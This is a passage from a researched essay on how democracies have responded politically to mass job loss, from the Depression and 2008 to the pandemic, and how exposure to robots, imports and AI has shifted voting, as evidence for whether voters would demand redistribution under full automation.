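The main objection is that inequality also fell a great deal in peacetime and in countries that did not fight. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet the richest 1% of Swedes saw their share of the country's private wealth fall from about half around 1920 to about a fifth in the 1970s. Scheidel replies that Sweden armed heavily and feared invasion, so the wars affected it too. That is true, but it stretches his thesis, since nearly all European countries in that period were preparing for a war.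 The economic historian Daniel Waldenström argues in *Richer and More Equal* (2024) that much of the fall in wealth inequality across the West came from ordinary people buying homes and building up pensions, which mattered more in the long run than the destruction of large fortunes.

Waldenström's explanation suggests that equality depends less on bloodshed, but people paid for those homes and pensions mostly out of wages. It therefore doesn't show how people without capital could acquire any after full automation, unless the state gave it to them.

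### Industrial history as grounds for optimism

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein draw a much more hopeful lesson in *Liberalism Forever*, an essay from August 2026. They compare today's pessimists about AI with Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, including pressure on wages and the concentration of capital and power, and predicted a crisis that only a new kind of society could solve. Instead, wages rose enormously, inequality fell and political power spread. They credit liberal institutions, because markets found new uses for people's work and democracies built welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, so Salib and Goldstein think our inability to see how democracies will adapt to AI is a poor reason to expect them to fail.

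They apply this directly to job loss. If AI displaced most workers, nearly everyone would demand redistribution, instead of just a poor minority, because voters do not want to starve. Enough redistribution would also keep ordinary people as the economy's main customers, so firms would go on producing what people want.

History supports them on the eventual outcome, but adaptation was very slow. These are some of the main steps for an English farm labourer.

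| Year | Change | Years after the Swing riots |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Vote for middle-class men | 2 |
| 1834 | Harsher Poor Law | 4 |
| 1867 | Vote for many working men in towns | 37 |
| 1884 | Vote for most farm labourers | 54 |
| 1908 | State pension for poor people over 70 | 78 |
| 1918 | Vote for all men and most women over 30 | 88 |
| 1948 | National Health Service | 118 |

A labourer who was 20 at the time of the riots would have been 74 when most farm labourers got the vote. Wages were slow to improve too. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Most workers eventually benefited from machines through the market, but this took two generations.

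In today's democracies, nearly all adults can vote and governments already run pensions and unemployment benefits, so these countries would not have to repeat the first 88 years of the table. Britain in 1830 had markets and property rights but was not a democracy, so its slow response is weak evidence of how fast an electorate can act when most voters are losing their jobs. However, AI could displace people much faster than threshing machines did.

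A harder problem for Goldstein and Salib is that adaptation may have depended on people being needed. Wages rose because machines and workers were complements, and full automation would end that. Workers could also strike, and the state needed soldiers. The British reform of 1918 illustrates the need for soldiers, because the old residence rules would have denied the vote to many men who were away fighting. One of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy is Acemoglu and Robinson's, which relies partly on the threat of revolt. Goldstein and Salib accept that surveillance might remove this threat but, like Trammell and Patel, think new weapons could strengthen it.

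Some of the gains went to people who were not needed as workers or soldiers. The pension of 1908 was introduced in peacetime for people over 70. In 1909 the House of Lords, where landowners dominated, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes to help pay for it. The government fought two elections over the issue in 1910, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block budgets. Most of the voters who supported pensions were still working, though, and could expect to draw one themselves or had parents who would otherwise depend on them. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues also found that democracies raised more tax between 1960 and 2010, and that war had no measurable effect in that period. So votes have had some effect without mass armies, though most people in these electorates also did work that the economy needed.

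Goldstein and Salib also dispute the comparison with oil states. They note that the theory of the rentier state is about governments that own a resource and sell it abroad, whereas a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on its citizens for revenue. Those citizens would be the AI's owners, however, and if they were few, the government would have more reason to listen to them than to everyone else. Goldstein and Salib answer that narrow ownership would make redistribution easier. If a single company owned all the AI, they argue, a majority could vote to take it over, and the losers would be too few to win an election.

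This repeats the median voter argument, and it assumes that owners could resist only by voting. In support, Goldstein and Salib say that top tax rates in liberal societies are "durably high". They are high compared with 1913, but the American top rate has fallen from 94% in 1944 to 37%, even though the rich have always been a small minority of American voters.

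## What democracies did when jobs vanished: the 1930s, 2008 and the pandemic

Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution if AI takes most people's jobs. No electorate has been through that, but millions of people in rich democracies lost their jobs within a short period in the Great Depression of the 1930s, after the financial crisis of 2008, and in the pandemic of 2020. The table compares six cases. The Swedish figure covers only trade union members, and unemployment in the whole workforce was much lower.

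| Country and crisis | Peak unemployment | Time until large-scale help | Who paid | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1930s | About 25% (1933) | Over three years | Borrowing, taxes on goods and wages, some taxes on the rich | Social insurance |
| Sweden, 1930s | Almost 25% (1933) | About two years | Borrowing, then inheritance tax | Subsidised unemployment insurance |
| Germany, 1930s | About 30% (1932) | Government cut help instead | Taxpayers, public employees, the unemployed | Dictatorship until 1945 |
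| United States, 2008 | 10% (2009) | Five months | Borrowing | Bank regulation |
| United States, 2020 | 14.8% (April 2020) | Two weeks | Borrowing | Very little |
| Britain, 2020 | About 5% | Days | Borrowing | Very little |

### The New Deal

Herbert Hoover, the American president when the Depression began, left relief mainly to states, cities and charities, which were running out of money. Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933, more than three years after the stock market crash, and by January 1934 a federal agency employed about four million people on public works. The Social Security Act of 1935 set up old-age pensions and unemployment insurance. It left out farm and domestic workers, and the pensions depended on a tax on wages.

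Congress also raised taxes on the rich, increasing the top income tax rate from 25% to 63% in 1932, while Hoover was still president, and to 79% through a 1935 law. But the 79% rate applied only to income above $5 million a year, and reportedly only John D. Rockefeller Jr. paid it. For most of the decade, taxes on alcohol, tobacco and other goods brought in more than the individual income tax. High rates did not reach many more people until the Second World War.

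Roosevelt won 57% of the vote in 1932 and 61% in 1936, while the Socialist candidate's share fell from about 2% to less than 0.5%. The most popular radical was Huey Long, a senator who wanted to confiscate the largest fortunes and give every family a share. Roosevelt proposed the 1935 tax increase partly to win over Long's supporters. An assassin killed Long that September, so voters never had the chance to vote on his plan in a national election.

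In the 1930s, with a quarter of workers unemployed, Americans voted for public works and social insurance, but hardly any voted for public ownership. Three quarters of workers still had jobs, though, so this is only a rough guide to how people would vote if hardly anyone had one.

### Sweden's bargain with the farmers

Sweden had a large socialist party, which makes it a better test. In 1928 the Social Democrats campaigned for heavier inheritance taxes to spread wealth, and their share of the vote fell from 41% to 37%. In 1932 they campaigned mainly on public works for the unemployed and won 42%. They still lacked a majority, so in 1933 they made a deal with the Farmers' League. Farmers got price supports, and unemployed workers got public works jobs at normal wages. The government borrowed the money and raised inheritance tax to repay it. In 1934 it added state subsidies for the unemployment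 insurance that trade unions ran.

The Social Democrats then governed almost without a break until 1976 and built most of the Swedish welfare state after the war. They left most industry in private hands. A commission that had studied nationalisation since 1920 closed in the mid-1930s without recommending any.

Public works probably did less for Sweden's recovery than the cheaper currency, which had helped exporters since 1931, but voters still gave the government credit. The Social Democrats won power on a programme that stopped short of socialism, and they could pass it only by making concessions to farmers. Under full automation, farmers and factory workers would both have lost their work, so they might not need to trade concessions for each other's support.

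### Germany's austerity

Germany introduced national unemployment insurance in 1927, eight years before the United States. Workers and employers funded it with contributions from wages, so it ran short of money just as more people claimed. In March 1930 the last Weimar government with a majority in parliament broke up over how to cover the shortfall.

The next chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, governed largely by emergency decree. Between 1930 and 1932, the national government's spending fell by 14% in real terms and state spending by 8%. Brüning cut public employees' pay, restricted unemployment benefits, and raised income tax, with the largest percentage increases in the lower brackets. He also hoped that visible suffering would win foreign sympathy and help end Germany's reparations for the First World War.

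In *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021) tested whether these measures helped the Nazis, using results from about a hundred cities and a thousand districts in the four elections between 1930 and 1933. In their main test they followed each city over time, controlling for unemployment and local economic activity. Where austerity was one standard deviation harsher (roughly the gap between an average place and a hard-hit one), the Nazi vote was a quarter to a half of a standard deviation higher.

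Cities in worse economic trouble may have cut spending more and also turned to the Nazis for reasons other than the cuts, so Galofré-Vilà and colleagues looked at cuts that cities did not choose. When the national government reduced its transfers, the cities that had relied on them most lost the most. The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different budgets. Cuts were linked to Nazi support in both tests. Where health spending fell more, death rates were higher and the swing to the Nazis was larger.

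The Nazi vote rose from under 3% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932. It slipped to 33.1% that November, after a new chancellor began to ease austerity, but President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor less than three months later. The study cannot show how much of the national rise austerity caused, because it compares places with one another and the whole country suffered some austerity.

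The unemployed were more likely to vote Communist. The Nazis did better among people with slightly more money, who still had something to lose from tax increases and spending cuts. People who want economic protection can still vote for a party that will abolish elections. A Nazi pamphlet of May 1932 promised to do everything possible to maintain social insurance, so the party's voters were not necessarily against the welfare state.

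### Which democracies turned to extremists

Germany was an unusual case. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) examined support for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, most of them fascist or communist, in 171 elections across 28 countries between the wars. The average vote for such parties rose from under 4% in the last election before the slump to almost 11%, taking each party's best result afterwards.

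The fascist vote depended on how the economy had done over three years or more, and a single bad year made no reliable difference. In countries with a fascist vote, that vote was about 1.75 percentage points higher when growth over three years was about 13 points lower. The effect was larger in countries that had not been democracies before 1914, but even this larger effect accounts for only about 8 of the more than 30 points the Nazis gained between 1928 and 1932.

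In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 percentage points after 1929, and the depth of the slump made little difference. Countries that had lost the First World War were much more vulnerable. This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, most of which have held elections for generations, but a fully automated economy would strain them in a way that none of these countries experienced.

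The slump had no measurable effect on the Communist vote, even though many people saw it as a crisis of capitalism. De Bromhead and colleagues attribute this partly to the Communists' strategy. From 1928 the Communists treated moderate socialists as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances. Many moderate socialists, meanwhile, were waiting for capitalism to collapse instead of proposing a remedy. Fascists promised that the state would act. So the failure of an economic system does not by itself send voters to the left, and which parties gain votes depends on which ones offer a credible plan.

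### Elections after 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the American government responded much faster than Hoover had. Congress approved up to $700 billion to rescue banks in October and a stimulus of about $800 billion in February 2009. Some states eventually paid unemployment benefits for up to 99 weeks. European governments also began with stimulus, but many of them cut spending from 2010. Unemployment in Greece reached almost 28% in 2013, higher than the American peak in the Depression.

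*The political aftermath of financial crises* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers more than 800 elections and over 100 financial crises in 20 democracies since 1870. In the five years after a crisis, the far-right vote rose by about a third on average, for example from 9% to 12%. The far left did not gain as much. Governments' majorities shrank, parliaments split into more parties, and anti-government demonstrations almost tripled.

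Most of these effects had faded after ten years, and they were weaker after other recessions, even very deep ones. Funke and colleagues suggest that people blame a financial crisis on favouritism and bad policy, and resent the bailouts, whereas they may excuse a recession that follows an oil shock or a war. If this is right, the reaction to job losses from AI may depend on whom people blame. A government that had subsidised AI companies, or rescued them after a crash, could expect a worse reaction than one that seemed merely unlucky.

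Greece did turn left. The radical left party Syriza went from under 5% of the vote in 2009 to 36% in January 2015, on a promise to end austerity. That summer depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the government had to close the banks. In a referendum on 5 July, 61% of voters rejected the terms that Greece's creditors set for further loans. About a week later the government accepted similar terms, because the alternative was probably bankruptcy and an exit from the euro, and so it could not deliver the change people had voted for. A country with its own currency and less foreign debt would have had more room to act, but the episode shows how quickly money can leave when a radical government takes office.

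### How losing a job changes what people want

Margalit (2013) measured how losing a job changed Americans' views on welfare, which we cannot infer from the far right's gains. Margalit interviewed the same sample four times between July 2007 and March 2011 and compared people's answers before and after they lost a job. Losing a job made people 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to support more welfare spending. A fall in income had a much smaller effect. Republicans and independents changed their views most, moving closer to Democrats, whose views changed little.

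But as people found new work, their support for welfare often fell again, especially on the right. Margalit concludes that they were responding to an immediate need and had not changed their political outlook.

National support for welfare fell because people who had kept their jobs became less favourable to it, and they far outnumbered those who had lost theirs. If 5% of voters lose their jobs and their support rises by 25 points, this adds 1.25 points to national support, and a fall of about 1.3 points among everyone else cancels it. If 60% of voters lost their jobs and their support rose by the same amount, support among the rest would have to fall by 37.5 points to cancel it.

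A recession can turn people with jobs against welfare, and Barnes and Troeger (2015) found evidence in British interviews and in surveys from 32 countries that the main reason is worry about government deficits. Insecurity about one's own job raises support for welfare spending, while a weak national economy lowers it because people expect that the government cannot afford the spending. Automation would presumably raise total income, so this objection should be weaker, though it would remain if the government could not tax the owners who received that income.

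The effect of job loss on attitudes also depends on the country. Sachweh compared three countries after 2008 and found that people in Britain wanted more public welfare if they had lost a job themselves, while people in Sweden wanted more if someone they knew had lost one. In Germany there was no clear pattern. If voters react to job losses among people they know, a majority for redistribution could form before most people are out of work.

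These studies measured support for ordinary welfare spending, a much smaller step than socialist policies, but they support the first of the four links better than the election results do. Losing a job makes people want more help, even if they used to oppose it, and under full automation they would not find new jobs and change their minds back.

### The pandemic: fast relief, mostly borrowed

On 27 March 2020, two weeks after President Trump declared a national emergency, the United States enacted the CARES Act. It cost $1.7 trillion, and a second relief law in December cost $868 billion, according to Semler's *New Census Bureau data*. The American Rescue Plan of March 2021 added about $1.9 trillion, bringing the total to about a fifth of annual GDP. Most adults received three payments of up to $1,200, $600 and $1,400. Unemployed people got an extra $600 a week until the end of July 2020,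 so many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs.

European governments mostly paid employers to keep their staff. Britain covered 80% of furloughed workers' wages, up to £2,500 a month, and at the peak in May 2020 the scheme supported almost nine million jobs. Germany's older short-time work scheme covered about six million people that spring. Unemployment therefore rose much less than in the United States. But governments used these schemes expecting the jobs to come back. If automation had eliminated the jobs permanently, governments would have been paying firms to keep workers they no longer needed.

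The public's reaction also differed from 2008. Zola (2024) analysed German survey data in *COVID-19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* and found that support for unemployed people and their benefits rose generally as the pandemic began, and rose further among those who lost their jobs. Governments had closed workplaces, so it was hard to blame people for being out of work.

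So for a short time, democracies with both conservative and left-wing leaders handed out money on a scale hard to imagine a few months earlier. But they borrowed almost all of it, and investors and central banks bought the debt. Owners of capital gave up very little, and share prices soon passed their earlier peak. Governments could agree quickly partly because they put off deciding who would pay, which they could not do with a permanent income for everyone.

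### The child tax credit

The expanded child tax credit was the part of American relief that came closest to a basic income. In 2021 Congress raised the credit from $2,000 per child to $3,600 for children under six and $3,000 for older ones, and extended the full amount to parents who earned little or nothing. About 27 million children had previously received less than the full credit because their families' incomes were too low, according to Michener (2023) in *Policy Feedback in the Pandemic*. The government identified most families automatically from tax records and paid half the money in monthly instalments from July to December.

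US child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, the lowest rate on record, according to the Census Bureau's *Expansions to Child Tax Credit Contributed to 46% Decline in Child Poverty* (2022). These figures use the Supplemental Poverty Measure, which counts taxes and benefits as well as cash income. Congress let the expanded child tax credit expire at the end of 2021, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. It was 13.4% in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026). Officials have since corrected an error in the poverty lines for 2019 to 2024, but *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026) found that this changed overall poverty rates by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

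The end of the credit explains only part of the rebound in child poverty. Michener cites an estimate that the whole credit kept 2.9 million children out of poverty in 2021, about 4% of American children. Child poverty rose by more than seven percentage points the next year, so much of the rise must have come from the end of stimulus payments and other aid.

President Biden asked Congress to extend the expansion, and the House voted for another year of it. But the Senate was evenly divided, so Democrats needed all their senators, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to support the bill. Public pressure was weak. Washington Monthly's *Nancy Pelosi on the Child Tax Credit* (2021) quotes a YouGov poll in which only 30% of voters wanted to make the expansion permanent and 46% opposed it. The article puts the cost at about $100 billion a year at first, which was about 0.4% of GDP. If capital's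 share of income is 40%, sharing out half of all capital income would cost about fifty times as much.

### Why the relief did not last

Supporters of the credit had hoped that its popularity would keep it in place. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a new policy changes what people want and how they organise. Social Security is the standard example. Michener describes how it gave older people a shared interest, a powerful lobby in AARP (an organisation for older Americans), and a large federal agency whose officials could defend the programme. Payments of the expanded credit lasted only six months, which left little time to build similar support.

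Many parents may not have known what the payments were. The poverty researcher Natasha Pilkauskas told the Los Angeles Times (2023) that some recipients probably took the money for another temporary stimulus payment. By April 2022, a few months after the payments stopped, voters who had benefited from them had come to lean Republican, even though the Democrats had introduced them (The Week, *Voters who benefitted from Biden's expanded child tax credit now lean Republican*). Rendleman and Yoder found that governors who introduced state tax credits for low-paid workers did win votes, but only in the first years.

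Losing the money had a longer effect. According to Brookings' *The loss of the 2021 expanded Child Tax Credit deepened economic pessimism* (2026), each $1,000 a family lost lowered its score on a consumer confidence index by about 1.7 points. The effect lasted through 2024, and families also thought worse of the government's economic policies. But people who are generally dissatisfied with a government can as easily vote for an opposition that offers them less as demand that the credit be restored. In 2025 a Republican Congress raised the maximum credit to $2,200 but, according to the Columbia Center on Poverty and Social Policy's *What Could 2024 Child Poverty Rates Have Looked Like*, left in place the rules that limit it for poorer families.

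Inflation made generous relief harder to defend. American prices rose by about 9% in the year to June 2022, partly because of supply problems and the war in Ukraine, but also because relief gave people more money to spend while businesses could not produce as much. Relief should cause less inflation under full automation, because machines would keep producing goods whether or not people worked.

Probably the most important reason is that the law ended the expansion on a fixed date, so its supporters needed a new majority to keep it. Obama's 2010 health insurance law had no end date, so it would stay in place unless its opponents won a majority to remove it. For most of its early years, more Americans disliked the law than liked it. Yet in 2017, with Republicans in control of the presidency and both houses of Congress, the repeal failed in the Senate by one vote.

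### What made reforms last

The reforms that lasted were permanent laws from the start, and politicians had usually prepared them before the crisis. European countries had run social insurance schemes for decades before Roosevelt adopted the idea. Obama had campaigned on health insurance before Lehman Brothers failed. Even the pandemic produced an example in Spain, which introduced a permanent minimum income for poor households in May 2020. The governing parties had agreed on one before the virus arrived.

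Time in office also helped, because Democrats held the American presidency for twenty years from 1933, and millions of people were drawing pensions by the time Republicans won it back. The length of the Depression kept up demand for reform too, as American unemployment was still about 15% in 1940. In the pandemic, unemployment was back below 4% by the end of 2021, when the Senate was deciding whether to extend the child credit.

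Roosevelt had another explanation for Social Security's strength. He thought workers would feel entitled to their pensions because they had paid into the programme, so "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. Under full automation people would have no wages to contribute, so something else would have to make them feel entitled to a basic income. Personal stakes in a public wealth fund might do so, though Alaska's legislators have cut the popular dividend from their state's fund many times.

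Germany's democracy was only eleven years old when Brüning took office. In the middle of a long slump, his government cut social protection by emergency decrees, which parliament accepted without formal debate. The parties that supported the constitution could not agree on an alternative. In Sweden, workers and farmers agreed on a common programme within about two years of the slump, before an extreme party could offer one.

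None of these democracies adopted socialist policies in response to unemployment. The closest case, Britain's nationalisations after 1945, followed a war in which almost everyone had work. Large job losses have more often led to insurance, temporary payments or a stronger far right, at least while most voters still had jobs.

### Sudden shocks and slow displacement

In the pandemic, everyone lost something at the same time, nobody could blame the unemployed, and governments acted within weeks. But AI may displace people gradually, one occupation after another. Suppose each year it takes the jobs of a different 1.5% of workers, and half of those out of work find another job. After twenty years, 30% of workers will have lost a job to AI, but no more than about 3% will ever be out of work because of it at once. If people react as the Americans in Margalit's study did, most of the displaced will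 have stopped asking for more welfare by the time the next group starts asking.

Slow displacement would also make it easier to blame individuals for choosing the wrong career or refusing to retrain. It would produce no single emergency like the one that pushed Congress to act in March 2020, but governments would have more time to write permanent laws. They could pass laws in advance for payments that rise automatically as the labour share falls, so that opponents would need a majority to stop them.

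If displaced people stop finding new jobs, their numbers will grow, and slow displacement will come to look more like the Depression. Support for redistribution should then last longer, because fewer people will recover and lose interest. But the 1930s suggest that years of decline are more dangerous to democracy than one bad year. National output would probably be growing, unlike in the 1930s, so governments could afford to prevent that decline if they could tax the gains. In the early years, the losses would probably fall on particular towns and occupations while the rest of the country prospered, as they did when industrial robots and cheap imports arrived.

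## How workers exposed to machines and imports have voted

Robots and Chinese imports eliminated thousands of jobs in some towns and very few in similar ones. Researchers have compared how these towns voted afterwards, and their studies are the most direct evidence available on whether people who lose work to machines vote for redistribution. Most of these studies find that the towns that lost more jobs moved to the right.

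### How the comparisons work

To measure a town's exposure to robots, researchers take each industry's share of local jobs, multiply it by the number of robots per thousand workers that the industry has added nationally, and add up the results. If carmakers employ 10% of a town's workers and have added eight robots per thousand workers across the country, they contribute 0.8 to the town's exposure, whether or not the local car factory has bought any robots.

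However, an industry may buy robots because it is in trouble, and that trouble could change its workers' votes even without the robots. Many studies therefore use only the part of a country's robot adoption that is predicted by adoption in the same industries abroad. If German and French car factories were installing robots at the same time as American ones, the likely reason is that robots had become better or cheaper, not that American carmakers were in trouble. This method does not solve the problem if the same trouble hit the industry everywhere. Studies of imports use the same method, with Chinese sales to other rich countries in place of robot adoption abroad.

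The method detects only differences between places. If news about robots moved every town 2 points towards a party, and job losses moved exposed towns another 3, the study would report an effect of 3 points. Under full automation every town would be exposed, so researchers would have no unexposed towns for comparison. Even in hard-hit towns, most households still lived on wages. Few large parties offered to share out most capital income, so these elections cannot show how many people would have voted for such a policy.

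### Robots and the radical right

Most studies of robots and voting stop at 2016, well before generative AI. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tested across 3,108 American counties whether Donald Trump gained more over the previous Republican candidate where exposure to robots had grown faster. In their preferred estimate, which is based on each area's industries in 1980, each extra robot per thousand workers added 1.3 percentage points to Trump's vote share. They calculated that if exposure had grown by 95% less between 2011 and 2015, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and therefore the presidency.

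The calculation about the presidency is fragile. In it, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by only 0.01% of the vote. When Frey and colleagues used each area's industries in 2011 instead of 1980, the estimate fell to about 0.5 points, at which Clinton would have gained only Michigan and still lost. When they used robot adoption in Europe together with all their controls, the plausible range was from well below zero to far above it. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so almost any small influence could have decided the election. The finding that Trump gained more in exposed counties is more secure.

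*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studies individuals in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, because robots create winners and losers within the same town. To measure each person's exposure, it estimates which job they would probably have held before robots spread, and combines this with how easily machines could do that job and how fast the country was adopting robots. Using people's current jobs would be misleading, because a former welder who now drives a delivery van would look safe from robots even though robots may be the reason for the change of job.

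People at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely than people at the 25th to vote for the radical right, nationalist parties that oppose immigration. Bocconi University, where the three researchers work, calls this a very strong effect because average support for these parties was only about 5%. But these figures imply that more than nine in ten of the more exposed people did not vote for them. The link remained after Anelli and colleagues controlled for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and worries about status. More exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy, and in an earlier working paper the same researchers found that they felt less able to influence politics.

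### Chinese imports and the American Congress

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) examined how this growth affected American politics. The table compares an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th. The figures cover 2002 to 2010, except those for Fox News, which cover 2004 to 2012.

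| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed area | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout among registered voters | +2.6 points | Very unlikely |
| Fox News' share of cable news viewing | +5.2 points | Unlikely |
| Donations from left-wing donors | +35% | Unlikely |
| Donations from right-wing donors | +23% | Possibly |
| Republican share of the vote for Congress | −0.5 points | Easily |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | +11.8 points | Unlikely |

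Republicans became much more likely to win exposed districts even though their share of the vote hardly changed. They seem to have gained votes in close districts and lost them in safe ones. The gains did not appear until 2010, when many candidates of the Tea Party, a movement against taxes and government spending, entered Congress. By 2016 the more exposed district was 13 percentage points more likely to have a conservative Republican as its representative. Exposed districts therefore ended up with representatives much more opposed to redistribution.

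The effect also depended on race. Majority-white counties became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while counties where white people were a minority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. About 86% of districts had a white majority, so Republicans gained overall. Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive", and warn that splitting the data this way makes false findings more likely.

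Turnout rose with import competition, whereas Chugunova and colleagues found that it fell where robots took jobs. This may be because politicians can promise tariffs against imports.

### Machine tools in the 1970s and 1980s

Automation was moving American workers away from the Democrats long before robots became common. From the 1970s, computers began to control the lathes, presses and grinders that skilled machinists had operated by hand. *The Political Fallout of Machine Tool Automation* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2024) found that metalworkers more exposed to these tools had less confidence in American institutions and identified less with the Democratic Party.

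In a draft paper, Boustan and colleagues measure the effect by the share of twelve institutions, such as Congress, the press and large companies, in which a worker had at least some confidence. In the early 1970s the average American had at least some confidence in about ten. Moving from the least to the most exposed metal industry lowered the share by about 3 percentage points outside the South and 6 points in the South, where unions were weaker.

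The effect on votes is less certain. In the draft, Democrats lost votes to both Republicans and third parties in the exposed parts of the South, and turnout fell elsewhere. But the abstract of the published version reports that third parties gained and turnout fell in the South. The effect of the machines is also hard to isolate because white Southerners were leaving the Democrats over civil rights in these years.

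Total employment did not fall in the more exposed areas, but many of the new jobs paid less than the ones they replaced. People can lose trust in institutions even if they are not out of work for long.

### What exposed workers want

Surveys have found more support for redistribution among workers exposed to automation, although their votes alone could suggest that they turn against it. Thewissen and Rueda found that Europeans in routine jobs, which follow set procedures and are easier to automate, favour redistribution more than other people do. Dermont and Weisstanner found the same, but according to *They're Coming for You!*, by Haglin, Jordan and Ferguson, these workers were no more likely than others to support a universal basic income.

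Workers who want more redistribution may still dislike a basic income, because it pays people who have not lost anything and does not depend on having worked. Haglin and colleagues note that European trade unions often oppose it, partly because it might weaken them in wage negotiations. Most of these objections concern fairness between workers and non-workers, and they should be less persuasive if almost nobody has a job.

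Haglin and colleagues also surveyed 3,600 Americans online in November 2019, though the sample was not representative of the country. People who thought a machine would take their own job were more likely to support a basic income. The difference came mainly from Republicans, since Democrats tended to support it anyway. Respondents knew little about their own risk. Expert ratings of how easily machines could do each job explained less than 1% of the variation in workers' expectations. On a scale from 1 to 4, people in the most threatened jobs rated their risk only 0.15 points higher than people in the safest.

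This may partly explain why the political response to automation has been weak so far. If the threat changes only the views of people who believe in it, a large risk that few workers notice will produce little demand for redistribution.

### Why people who favour redistribution might vote for the right

The survey results and the election results conflict less than they seem to. If exposure to robots led 10 more workers in every 100 to favour redistribution and 4 more to vote for the radical right, the 10 and the 4 could be entirely different people.

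Others may hold both views and find a party that suits them. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the populist right in western Europe as "increasingly pro-welfare". France's National Rally opposed raising the pension age in 2023, and Trump promised in 2016 not to cut Social Security or Medicare, the health insurance for older Americans. Radical-right parties usually want to reserve benefits for citizens, which may appeal to a worker who fears competition from immigrants for jobs and benefits. However, *The Electoral Coalition of the Radical Right in Western Europe* notes that these parties are less left-wing on economics than those in eastern Europe. None of these parties has proposed sharing out most capital income, which would go much further than defending pensions.

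Some voters want the social standing that came with a skilled trade, which redistribution through cash payments cannot restore. Thomas Kurer followed workers in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over time and found that worry about losing social status moved routine workers towards the populist right more than acute hardship did. Similarly, Germans who still had something to lose were more likely than the unemployed to vote for the Nazis. It is hard to say how this would work after full automation. If everyone's occupation disappeared at once, few people would fall relative to their neighbours, but many might still miss being needed.

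Workers may also blame the wrong cause. A study by Nicole Wu, cited in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025), found that workers attribute their insecurity to trade and immigration instead of automation. Yet in a 2014 poll that Frey and colleagues quote, 35% of jobless Americans who were able to work gave technology as a reason for being out of work, and 32% said that jobs had gone overseas. Politicians, however, were offering tariffs and border controls, while hardly any proposed to limit robots or share the profits from them.

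Autor and colleagues cite a theory by Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini in which people can identify with either a class or a cultural group. When class matters most, poorer voters want redistribution. When globalisation makes the conflict between nationalists and cosmopolitans more prominent, people who lose from globalisation begin to identify with their nation or culture, and come to want more protection from imports and less redistribution. In support, Autor and colleagues point to research showing that members of Congress from districts exposed to imports voted for more protectionist bills, regardless of party.

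Autor and colleagues also describe a simpler explanation, which does not involve identity. When factories close, local tax revenue falls and more people claim benefits, so groups compete for what is left and each backs the party it expects to favour it. They cannot separate the two explanations with their data. The difference matters because competition over a shrinking budget should ease if the government can tax the gains from automation, whereas a change in how people see themselves could last.

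Unions used to steer workers who lost their jobs towards voting for the left. Piero Stanig, one of the researchers behind the European study of robots, told PsyPost that the decline of unions was probably part of the reason workers had turned right (*Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*). Robots may have contributed to that decline. In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) argues that American unions lost members and influence between 2004 and 2014 because robots made skilled workers more productive, so they gave up more by spending time on union activity.

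*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan et al., 2025) found that union members were largely spared the job losses from computer-controlled tools. That fits the smaller loss of confidence outside the South, where unions were stronger, though the two regions differed in many other ways. Full automation would leave unions with no workers to organise, and some other organisation would have to take over their role in politics.

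### Workers exposed to AI

Robots mainly replaced factory workers without degrees. AI is more useful in offices, and researchers usually call a job exposed if AI can do many of its tasks or help with them. This definition includes people who expect AI to make them more productive, so exposure to AI does not mean the same thing as exposure to robots.

Drawing on existing data and original experiments, Lall finds that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less favourable to redistribution than other people. They are also less likely to support the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Lall's explanation is that highly exposed workers tend to think AI will raise their pay without putting their jobs at much greater risk, so they expect to pay for redistribution rather than receive it. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economy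 of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), reported the same pattern.

By contrast, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* finds that people in jobs more exposed to AI were more likely to support the radical right across 26 European countries. The study measures exposure by comparing the tasks in each job with the abilities described in patents. Its survey data predate ChatGPT's release, so few of these workers can have been reacting to the AI systems that now threaten office work. Lall's finding is probably the better guide to opinion among exposed workers today, but the conflict shows how much the results depend on the measure of exposure.

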